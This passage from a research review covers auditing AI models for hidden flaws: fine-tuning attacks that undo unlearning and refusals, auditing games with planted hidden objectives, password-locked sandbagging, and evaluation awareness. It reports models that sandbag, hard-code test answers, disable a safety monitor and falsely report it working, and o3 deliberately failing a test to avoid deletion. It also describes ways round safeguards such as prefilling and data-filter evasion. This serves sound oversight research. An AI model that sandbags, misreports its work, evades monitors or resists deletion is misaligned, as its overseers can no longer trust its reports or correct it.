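TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, held accuracy to 0.36, but it damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluent text. The best input attack raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75 even on the original model, which had no knowledge removed, so a gain of a few points may have nothing to do with recovered knowledge. This caveat doesn't apply to the gains of 30 or 40 points from fine-tuning.

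### Why the estimate was conservative, and when it might not be

Auditors of closed models mostly want to know what users could do with prompts, including prompts that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues tested whether tampering could help estimate this. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much as the best of five input attacks. They then tried an input attack that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed and kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

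A plausible reason fine-tuning recovers knowledge that prompts miss is that a prompt can only draw out what the model would do with its present weights. If unlearning has left the knowledge in place and added something that suppresses it, a tester using prompts has to find one that gets around the suppression. Fine-tuning can weaken the suppression directly, so that the knowledge shows up in answers to ordinary questions.

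But this is not a guarantee. With enough examples and steps, fine-tuning could make a model give almost any answer, so it would always match the best prompt. That bound would be useless, because a tester could reach it by teaching the model biology it had never known. A short run avoids this problem, but it may stop too early or use the wrong examples, and then a clever prompt can do better, as the institute's attack did on five models.

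The 65 models are also closely related. All derive from one model with 8 billion parameters, and 64 come from only eight training runs. If one unlearning method is easy to reverse, it contributes eight favourable results.

In a smaller experiment, Che and colleagues tried to make nine versions of the same Llama model comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning again beat the five ordinary input attacks on eight of the nine versions. The exception was a version that its makers had trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, an attack by Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. A tester who treated fine-tuning as an upper limit would have underestimated what a skilled attacker could do by talking to the model.

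Tampering can also help predict which models are most vulnerable. The gentler kinds were the best predictors. Success from removing weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text correlated with success from the institute's attack, while the harsher fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as an upper bound on that success. Che and colleagues predicted the worst result from any input attack using four other attacks. When the four could include tampering attacks, the fit improved from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

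That is a modest gain, but it may understate the value of tampering. The input attacks were highly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97), so each already predicted the others well. A new kind of attack might be less correlated with them. However, tampering results on WMDP-Bio only weakly predicted how the models did on a different biology test from the institute, so an auditor should check before applying a result from one set of tasks to another.

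### Tampering with refusals

Unlike unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge, most safety training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to refuse certain requests. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals survive tampering in 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. They used nine attacks, eight of which fine-tune the model and one of which alters embeddings. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all.

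Researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. The hardened models were mostly no better than the rest. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to comply, so a company could accidentally weaken an open model's safeguards by adapting it for customer service.

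These scores count only attacks that lower a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit for Qwen3-8B, the most harmful version under one attack had fallen from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. A report that omitted this loss of ability would exaggerate the danger, since wrong instructions are of little use to a criminal.

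In preliminary tests with one of the attacks, Llama 3 scored 0.93 with 70 billion parameters and 0.83 with 8 billion, which is some evidence that refusals are also easy to remove from larger models. Hossain and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning with prompting, so this result does not show that fine-tuning overestimates what prompts can do.

### Measuring a real danger or adding a safety margin

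Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, so tampering tests measure a danger that exists as soon as the developer releases the model. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its pre-release testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 do not mention tampering attacks. The same tests are relevant to a closed model if someone might steal its weights or customers can fine-tune it.

Outsiders also have good reason to run these tests. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers on defences often report that a model withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. In attacks by other researchers, several hundred steps were enough to defeat the best of these defences.

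If a model will stay closed and nobody outside can fine-tune it, tampering tests serve as a stress test, and a bad result is harder to interpret. An auditor who retrains the model and then reports that it gives dangerous answers has described a model that no customer will ever use. Worse, a test that every model fails can't be used to distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. The *TAMPERBENCH* results come close to this, since all 21 models scored above 0.74.

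Che and colleagues reply that engineers design buildings to carry several times the load they expect, because their estimates may be wrong and conditions may change. Similarly, an auditor cannot try every prompt that users will think of, so it makes sense to test a model under more stress than any known prompt creates.

This is a reasonable argument for running the tests, but the comparison is imperfect. An engineer measures expected and test loads in the same units, so they know that a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Nobody has a common unit for prompts and fine-tuning. The link between them is a pattern, with some exceptions, that Che and colleagues found in 65 related models.

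If an auditor's serious attempts at fine-tuning fail to bring out hazardous knowledge from a model that otherwise works well, that is strong evidence that prompts will not bring it out either. But if fine-tuning does bring it out, that does not show that any prompt would.

The auditor has still learned which claims the developer can support. Suppose a developer says its model cannot help make a pathogen because unlearning has removed the knowledge. Results like those for representation rerouting would refute that claim. The developer could still argue that customers cannot access the knowledge, but it would then need evidence about its filters, monitoring and the security of its weights.

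Auditors could also make the test more useful by reporting how much tampering it took to make the model fail. A model that recovers its knowledge after one step on harmless papers has a much smaller safety margin than one that needs several hundred steps on hazardous ones, even though both fail. There is not yet an agreed standard for how many steps a model should withstand.

### Fine-tuning without the weights

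Auditors can run many of these tests without having the model's weights, by using a fine-tuning service like the one OpenAI offers for GPT-3.5. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers got past that model's refusals by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples.

A fine-tuning service could in principle run three of Che and colleagues' six tampering attacks and eight of the nine in *TAMPERBENCH*, since these all train a model on examples. It could not alter activations, remove chosen weights or return gradients unless the developer added those functions. Auditors also train models on examples to look for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability on a test.

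Fine-tuning services built for customers limit what an auditor can test. They screen the training data and may reject the harmful examples an auditor needs for the harshest tests. They may also prevent the auditor from changing most of the settings, such as the loss function or which weights are trained.

If an auditor gets only one fixed combination of settings and the model keeps refusing, the cause could be the model or the settings. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations for each attack because a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. Casper and colleagues say that finding good settings often takes weeks or months, so a developer could save an auditor a lot of time by sharing its own training code and the settings it uses.

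The data filter should stay on if the auditor wants to know what a malicious customer could do with the service, because the filter is part of that service. Hossain and colleagues describe work in which attackers evaded such filters, for example by mixing a little harmful data into a harmless set, so the auditor has reason to test the filter too. For a stress test of the model itself, the developer should train a separate copy with the filter off. Otherwise a good result might show only that the filter had rejected the auditor's examples.

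## Whether internal access helps auditors find hidden behaviour

Auditors looking for hidden behaviour often don't know which subject to test, unlike the researchers who used fine-tuning to recover hazardous biology. If a model favours one country in policy discussions, for example, an auditor may never bring up that country. An auditor who finds nothing therefore can't tell whether the model is harmless or the search missed something.

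Researchers can measure how well a search works by deliberately training a model to have a known flaw. Such a model is called a *model organism*. In an *auditing game*, one team trains model organisms and another investigates them without knowing what the first team did. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective in a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025.

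Two newer experiments seem to give conflicting results on internal access. In AuditBench, an AI investigator found more hidden behaviour with queries than with tools that read or change activations. In a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and others, human experts who relied mostly on queries did worse than chance, while probes and fine-tuning gave them better evidence.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

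For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, like flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

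The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used example answers that didn't disclose the behaviour, and the stricter one also penalised answers that did. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of training them in and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

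The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten possible behaviours, and a run succeeded if another model judged any of them right. The agent investigated each target 16 times in each configuration.

| Tool | How it works | Success |
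|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The agent sets system prompts, sends messages and continues conversations | 35.5% |
| Prefilling | The agent writes the first words of the target's answer, and the target continues | About 35%; 51.6% in batches |
| User-turn generation | The target writes the user's message instead of its own answer | About 35%; 53.2% in batches |
| Text completion | The target continues plain text that has no chat format | About 35%; 58.0% in batches |
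| Petri | The agent reads summaries of 50 conversations that another AI auditor held with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The target answers twice, once normally and once with its activations shifted towards those of an honest answer | 22.3% |
| Prefill steering | The same, but shifted towards the activations that confession-seeking prefills produce | Better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
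| Activation oracle | A language model trained to interpret activations describes them in words | Better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network breaks activations into features with labels, such as AI governance | Little benefit |
| Logit lens | The software turns activations from a middle layer into token scores, which show what the target was leaning towards | Little benefit |

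In the batch versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, following the agent's hint if there is one, and the agent gets all the answers at once.

The batch tools did best overall, but they succeeded mainly on models trained on documents. On those, batch text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confessions and 82.6% after the stricter training. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The difference makes sense, since a model trained on thousands of documents about its own quirk may well write another when given the start of a document. An auditor of a commercial model can't count on the model having been trained on such documents.

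How much the internal tools helped also depended on how the target model was trained. On document-trained models with the milder training against confessions, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same milder training, they made almost no difference. After the stricter training, they lowered the agent's success rate by about 3.5 points compared with chat alone. The conversation-trained models with the stricter training were the hardest targets. Nine of the 12 extra tools lowered the success rate on these models, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

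Sheshadri and colleagues also found a mistake in their training data. About 11% of the training pairs for the stricter method had taught the models to write a user's message where their own answer belonged, so the models sometimes invented a reply from the user. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so earlier figures are out of date.

### Evidence the agent could not use

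Some tools produced useful evidence even though the agent did badly with them. In two thirds of the runs that offered the single-input version of text completion, the agent never used it. The agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the batch version reliably exposed. With prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway. The batch versions helped partly because they did this work for the agent.

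Other tools misled the agent. Honesty steering often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone. For a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, the summaries raised its successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37.

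Even with relevant evidence, the agent still had to think of the right explanation. One target model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by picking out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent called this sycophancy.

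Internal evidence did sometimes help the agent. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs. It succeeded eight times with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government. With an activation oracle it succeeded 14 times, slightly fewer than the 15 it achieved with either batch prefilling or batch text completion.

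The comparison somewhat disadvantages the internal tools. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle always used the same 50 general prompts. The agent could give the batch tools a hint and run them again, but it couldn't ask about a particular law and then read the activations from that answer. A model that favours Russia in policy discussions may have little about Russia in its activations when someone asks about its goals.

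The experiment also does not show how much of the batch tools' success came from their unusual formats, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a tool that sends 100 varied prompts through ordinary chat. Such a tool might have found many of the same behaviours, though probably not the ones that appear when a document-trained model continues a document.

### Queries that ordinary customers cannot send

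AuditBench counts the three best tools as black-box because the agent sees only text, but an ordinary customer may be unable to use them. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers showing whose turn it is. A commercial interface normally adds these markers itself and lets the model write only its own turns. The three tools need more control than that. To make a model write the user's message, for example, the tester has to end the text just after the marker that opens the user's turn.

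Anthropic has removed prefilling from many of its recent models, starting no later than Sonnet 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts it when thinking is off, but Haiku 5.5 returns an error, according to the *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the same restriction for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists it for Sonnet 5.5.

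OpenAI used to offer raw text completion through a separate interface. In 2023, it labelled this interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new public models on it. *Deprecation notice*, a list on OpenAI's developer forum, gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for three models that used the interface, including GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

An outsider with an ordinary account for one of these Claude models therefore has roughly the same access as AuditBench's agent had in its chat-only runs. A developer could give auditors all three special formats without revealing any weights or activations. It has some reason not to give them to everyone, because users can also get around refusals by making an answer begin with "Sure".

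### Asking a model to finish the sentence

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar advantage for prefilling. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gives hints about a secret word. Another follows an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish. The third tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it when asked.

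A small language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess the secret from the main model's answer, with or without extra evidence. When the main model was made to start its reply with words such as "My secret is:", the auditor identified the hidden instruction (given five guesses) and the gender (where chance is 50%) more than 90% of the time each. Making the main model write the user's turn worked about as well. Cywiński and colleagues call this a "non-standard" form of access.

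The secret word was much harder to find, and almost every method failed, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Prefilling worked better when combined with a request for the word in another language, but an auditor would have to think of trying that.

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped the auditor, though less than prefilling. To check that the help came from the planted secret, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original models, which had not been trained on the secret. Those readings mostly did not help, except that the original model could already decode some of the hidden instructions.

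A model has to represent a secret internally only when it uses that secret. It can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret during the refusal. Internal readings helped more clearly when the prompts were ordinary requests that required the model to use its secret.

### Five models that might be underperforming

An auditor cannot identify sandbagging from bad answers alone, because a weak model also gives bad answers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team of three or four people prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

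The red team could prove its sandbagging models were capable of more because each had a password that unlocked its full performance. Cedar's password was a string of unused tokens at the start of the prompt. Oak sandbagged only on hacking exercises, and its password was two-space instead of four-space indentation in the description of its tools.

Cedar was especially hard to catch. The red team had trained this model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to reproduce the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. It gave the same wrong answers that an honest weak model would give, in much the same words, so the blue team had nothing contrived to notice.

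In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours, the raw weights and the test transcripts. It could read activations but could not train the models or use gradients. Phase two allowed training and added 80 person-hours. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
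| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a weak model | 95% | 95% |

Under the game's rules, the blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two. The phase-one success was partly luck, because the team was right that Oak was sandbagging but was more suspicious of the reasoning test, where Oak was not sandbagging, than of the hacking exercises.

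These totals are too small to measure how reliable the methods are. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time, and at most two right half the time. The blue team may also have exaggerated its confidence, since to win it had to report at least 90% confidence of sandbagging for every sandbagging model and no more than 50% for every harmless one. The team's observations of each model are more informative than its score.

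The model Yew shows how transcripts can mislead auditors. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked bigger. The blue team had the unpadded model for comparison and knew it was harmless. But the team expected more from a bigger model, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

Prompting had a similar problem. The team tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a harmless one. Harmless models often improved as much as Cedar or more, and different models responded to different prompts. The team found no sound way to tell which improvements were suspicious.

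### What the probes got right and wrong

The blue team trained probes on the activations of models told to play either an honest or a dishonest character, and Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many of the tests. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the scores were lower when Cedar received its password. The probe scores were real evidence of something the transcripts had not shown, but the blue team trusted its reading of the transcripts more and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

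The auditing team had some reason to be cautious about the probes. Double negatives and repeated answer options also set them off, and the red team had planted both habits in Baobab and Oak because it expected this effect. Maple looked deceptive compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set. The probes did not work at all on Oak, but the team knew to ignore them there because it had told Oak to sandbag and seen that the scores didn't rise.

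The researchers tried other internal methods after the game, and these looked no better. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes disrupted sandbagging and raised scores. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of about 9% of its original value on tasks where the models were sandbagging and about 4% on tasks where they were performing well, but the two sets of results overlapped a lot.

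Sparse autoencoders revealed features in Cedar related to giving incorrect information, which might have raised suspicion. But on the same tests, the strongest feature in the original Llama model was related to refusing unethical requests, although that model had refused nothing. An auditor who had only the feature labels could therefore have suspected the wrong model.

### Restoring performance with one example

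In phase two, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a transcript of a stronger model solving one test question, then measured the suspect model's accuracy on the rest of the test. On each task the team tried, one correct example was enough to raise Cedar's performance above the level its password unlocked, and the team changed its mind about Cedar.

The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Oak's password had raised the score by only 13, so the method revealed the sandbagging but greatly overestimated its extent.

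Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, which kept the blue team suspicious of it, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Almost every model became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and the example showed a sequence of moves that worked. The team also chose the training stage with the largest gain, which tends to favour lucky scores from any model.

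These false alarms matter much less when an auditor wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack than when the auditor wants to know whether it is hiding its ability. A model that can help after one example probably has most of the necessary skill, whether or not it was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training away possible sandbagging before measuring dangerous abilities, even when nobody can tell whether the model was sandbagging.

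A fine-tuning service would be enough for this if it accepted the auditor's example and saved the model at several stages of training. But the example has to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, while training Oak on other tasks left its hacking score unchanged. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either model.

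Correct examples to train on may also be hard to find, because nobody has a reference solution to an open-ended research problem. Training a reasoning model on another model's solution may disrupt its normal reasoning. A model that deliberately resists could perform well during training and then go back to sandbagging on other tasks, though neither Cedar nor Oak had learned to do this.

### An audit of models that sabotage openly

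Anthropic got a much better result when it tested its own audit on saboteurs that made no attempt to evade it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur was asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, then reported that the monitor was working again.

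Petri produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was one and less than 50% confidence that any harmless model was.

The audit relied on conversations, including some with prefilled answers, and on the private reasoning the models wrote before answering, but not on probes or other readings of activations. This was still more access than most customers get. Anthropic, for example, never returns the raw chain of thought of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and rejects prefilled answers for both. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to what this audit used.

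Petri's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had correctly flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but the averages hid this because all five models behaved badly in many smaller ways. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that the production version of Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better than any of the five, so the automatic scores would have exposed every saboteur if compared with that model's.

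The saboteurs were easier to find because they also left evidence outside Anthropic's own work, in some unrelated coding tasks. A model that only did slightly poor work, and nothing plainly destructive, would have been much harder to catch, as would one that recognised the audit and behaved well until it was over.

### Why the results differ

Query tools should look better in AuditBench than in a search for sandbagging, because most of the behaviours in AuditBench appear in what the model writes. A model that always flatters its users soon shows it, and the disabled monitor was strong evidence by itself. A wrong answer to a science question proves very little, because the model may not have known the right one. To catch Cedar, an auditor had to find out what it could have done, and one correct example revealed this while hours of reading did not.

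The two experiments also treated false alarms differently. All 56 of AuditBench's targets had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so a more suspicious agent would have lost nothing. In the sandbagging game, an auditor who accused every model would have scored two out of five, the same as the blue team in phase two.

Part of the difference comes from the adversary. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, but the red team in the sandbagging game set out to defeat a particular blue team. In an easier trial game, the red team trained one sandbagging model on the answers of a model told to underperform. Its mistakes were sometimes obviously deliberate, and the blue team caught it by reading transcripts, without accusing any harmless model.

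The rules favoured the probes, though, because the red team could train its models against the query methods it expected the blue team to use, but not against detectors that read activations. This setup reasonably represents a developer that keeps its detectors out of training. It provides little evidence of how probes would do against a dishonest developer, who could train a model to fool them.

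Some internal tools also weren't ready to use. The blue team needed a better set of ordinary conversations to compare probe scores with, and it had no time to train a sparse autoencoder for each model. AuditBench's versions needed several rounds of filtering before they were usable. Prefilling needs very little preparation, so it has an advantage in any test with a short deadline.

AuditBench's investigator was a small model that overlooked good clues. Better agents may well make more use of internal tools, and agents have improved quickly since Haiku 4.5. But the investigator's weakness may not fully explain the result, because the human experts in the sandbagging game also set aside a correct warning about Cedar from their probes. More access would not have helped them decide which of their conflicting results to believe, though a larger set of known harmless models might have.

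An auditor with only a week should probably ask for the special query formats and a fine-tuning service before asking for activations. Both are cheaper for the developer to provide, and they gave the clearest gains in these experiments. Activations are still worth having when there is time to test the probes, because on Cedar they carried a signal that the blue team could not find in its transcripts.

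### What planted flaws cannot show

Nobody knows how closely a planted flaw resembles one that arises by accident during training. Planting one usually means fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear traces in its activations. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without unrelated conversations, and the internal tools looked unrealistically good. When they added at least ten times as many unrelated examples, the tools' advantage disappeared.

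A flaw that developed gradually over a whole training run might be spread more widely through the model and be harder to read from its activations. It could also be easier to find if the model was sandbagging to protect some goal. Such a model might represent itself as cheating, which a probe could detect, and might have to work out its plan in a chain of thought that an auditor could read. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model and may have had no such representation.

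The same doubt applies to the most encouraging result, in which training on a single example restored full performance. Researchers had trained the model to sandbag, and sandbagging that arose without such training might be harder to remove.

AuditBench's 58.0% is not the chance that an auditor will find a hidden flaw in a commercial model. The same tool's success rate on the same 14 behaviours ranged from about 85% to about 31%, depending on whether the models had learned them from documents or conversations, and nobody knows which is closer to a natural flaw. Almost all of these planted flaws were also in open models much weaker than today's best. Cedar proves that a model can pass a determined search of its transcripts while hiding much of its ability, but not that any commercial model does this.

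Developers could provide better evidence when they discover a flaw that nobody planted. Before announcing the flaw, they could give outside auditors one version of the model that has it and one that doesn't, and see which kinds of access let the auditors tell the two apart.

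## Whether models that recognise tests make internal access necessary

Cedar showed its full ability only when a password appeared in the prompt. A model that can recognise a test does not need a password to behave differently when tested. If it behaves better whenever it detects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and it has already interfered with outside scrutiny. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute results showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor,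 but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

A model that recognises tests need not be acting strategically. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to how test questions look from one that uses signs of a test to pursue different objectives in different settings. It argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can settle what the second kind of model will do in use. The signs of a test can be as slight as prompts that are tidier than those real users write.

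### The argument from Apollo Research and AVERI

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, a May 2026 policy post written with AVERI, argues in four steps that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to cope with its ability to recognise tests.

1. Recent models recognise tests and sometimes behave differently when they do.
2. A deceptive model could therefore pass a test and misbehave in use.
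3. Reading the chain of thought catches this only if the model writes its suspicion down, and more capable models will probably get better at leaving it out.
4. Evaluators must therefore assume that awareness materially affects every black-box result, and they need tools that measure or suppress it inside the model.

The earlier steps do not fully justify the last one. A model that writes a working exploit during a test is able to write one, whether or not it recognised the test. The assumption makes more sense when an evaluator wants to rule out deception, because test recognition casts doubt on a clean result.

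Apollo and AVERI want outside evaluators to receive:

- the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access and versions of the model with fewer safeguards
- the model's activations and all relevant tools
- a *steerable endpoint*, an interface that runs the model with its awareness of tests suppressed, if the developer uses such steering itself
- the same access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that something else works equally well.

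Apollo tests models for deception, so it would itself use some of the access it is asking for. The two organisations do not ask for a copy of the weights, and they suggest that sensitive tests could take place in isolated environments. They also point out that the EU's Code of Practice already lists chain of thought, activations, gradients and logits as things a developer's in-house evaluators may need.

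### Editing a model's reasoning

Apollo's best evidence comes from its work with OpenAI on o3, a reasoning model. They measured covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. O'Brien describes one case from this work. During a chemistry test, o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models faced deletion. It worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test.

The researchers edited o3's reasoning to see whether its remarks about tests affected what it did. Apollo Research reports that when they removed the remarks, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

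The two starting rates differ, presumably because researchers can remove a remark only from reasoning that contains one. If so, removing the remark brought the rate in suspicious runs almost exactly to that in unsuspicious ones, while inserting one closed only about half the gap. An inserted sentence may affect the model less than a conclusion it has reached over several paragraphs.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the edits changed only the reasoning. Without them, runs in which o3 mentioned a test might have contained fewer covert actions for some other reason, such as an easier task. The rates still come from scenarios that evaluators built to tempt the model, so 24% is not an estimate of how often o3 acts covertly in ordinary conversations.

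To repeat the experiment, an auditor has to read the model's raw reasoning, edit it and let the model continue from the edited text. This is prefilling applied to the chain of thought. Ordinary accounts usually do not allow it, but a developer could offer it without exposing the model's activations.

An auditor needs a model's raw reasoning even to count its remarks about tests, because summaries can omit them. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared raw and summarised reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. A judging model found clear awareness of a test in 5.1% of the raw traces and 2.6% of the summaries, and weak signs of it in 53% of the raw traces and 29% of the summaries.

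The next token's logits may help monitor evaluation awareness, as Aranguri, a researcher at Goodfire, proposes. They can show that a model was likely to remark on being tested even when it did not. This would probably work less well on a model with no tendency to voice that thought.

Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning may also leave its test-specific behaviour in place. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use Python type hints (labels for the kind of value a variable holds) more often in prompts that resembled tests. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in the test-like prompts, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. An auditor who relied on the edited reasoning to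 simulate real use would have greatly overestimated how often the smaller model uses type hints outside tests.

### Awareness that appears only in activations

Anthropic looked for cases where Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. It used an *activation verbalizer*, which, like the activation oracle in AuditBench, describes a model's activations in words. During training, a second model tries to rebuild each activation from its description, which rewards informative descriptions, though they can still contain invented details.

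The conversations came from automated audits, in which one AI system plays out scenarios with another. Anthropic first discarded conversations whose scenario mentioned testing or monitoring. It then took a reading at the start of each of the model's turns and had a judge decide whether the resulting description suggested a test. Separately, it checked whether the model's answer or reasoning mentioned a test.

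| Sign of evaluation awareness | Share of the model's turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Apollo's post quotes the 6.5% and the 0.8%, but the 0.8% leaves out turns that showed both signs. In total, the model said it suspected a test in 1.1% of turns, and the verbalizer clearly flagged only about a quarter of those. One likely reason is that Anthropic took the reading just before each answer began, too early to detect a suspicion that arose partway through. Auditors who had the verbalizer would therefore still need the chain of thought.

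These are also shares of turns, and a long conversation contains many. Counted by conversation, 28.7% showed unspoken awareness at some point.

For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 real sessions in which its staff used Claude Code, its programming tool. The verbalizer flagged unspoken awareness of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%), so it does not flag such awareness indiscriminately. The model never stated this awareness in words. Anthropic notes, however, that false alarms may be more common when the stakes are higher, as they are in audits about shutdowns and weapons, so programming sessions are a lenient comparison.

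In one audit, a customer of a fictional credit union asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts and hinted at suicide. The model gently mentioned a crisis line, and in its reasoning treated the customer as someone who might be in distress. In the verbalizer's description, though, the assistant was "being systematically evaluated against a rubric". This does not show that the model would have treated a real customer worse. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that aroused the most unspoken suspicion and the rest. The 6.5% figure is how often the model seemed to register a test, while the o3 experiment measured the effect of suspecting one.

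Not all newer models follow the trend towards mentioning tests less often. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned them significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, gives more support to Apollo's third step. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

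In that analysis, an AI investigator used a verbalizer on conversations that other monitoring had already flagged. In some, the model registered that it was being tested, never mentioned it and behaved well. In others, the model registered that its surroundings were fake and took an unauthorised action. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. Because the conversations had already been flagged, the findings do not show how common either kind of case is.

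### How to build a probe and a steering vector

A *contrastive probe* starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Hua and colleagues (2025) used 16 pairs in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, and Heidari and colleagues reused them on six open models. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and the other "You are talking to a real user:". The researcher records the activations at the last token of each prompt and averages the differences:

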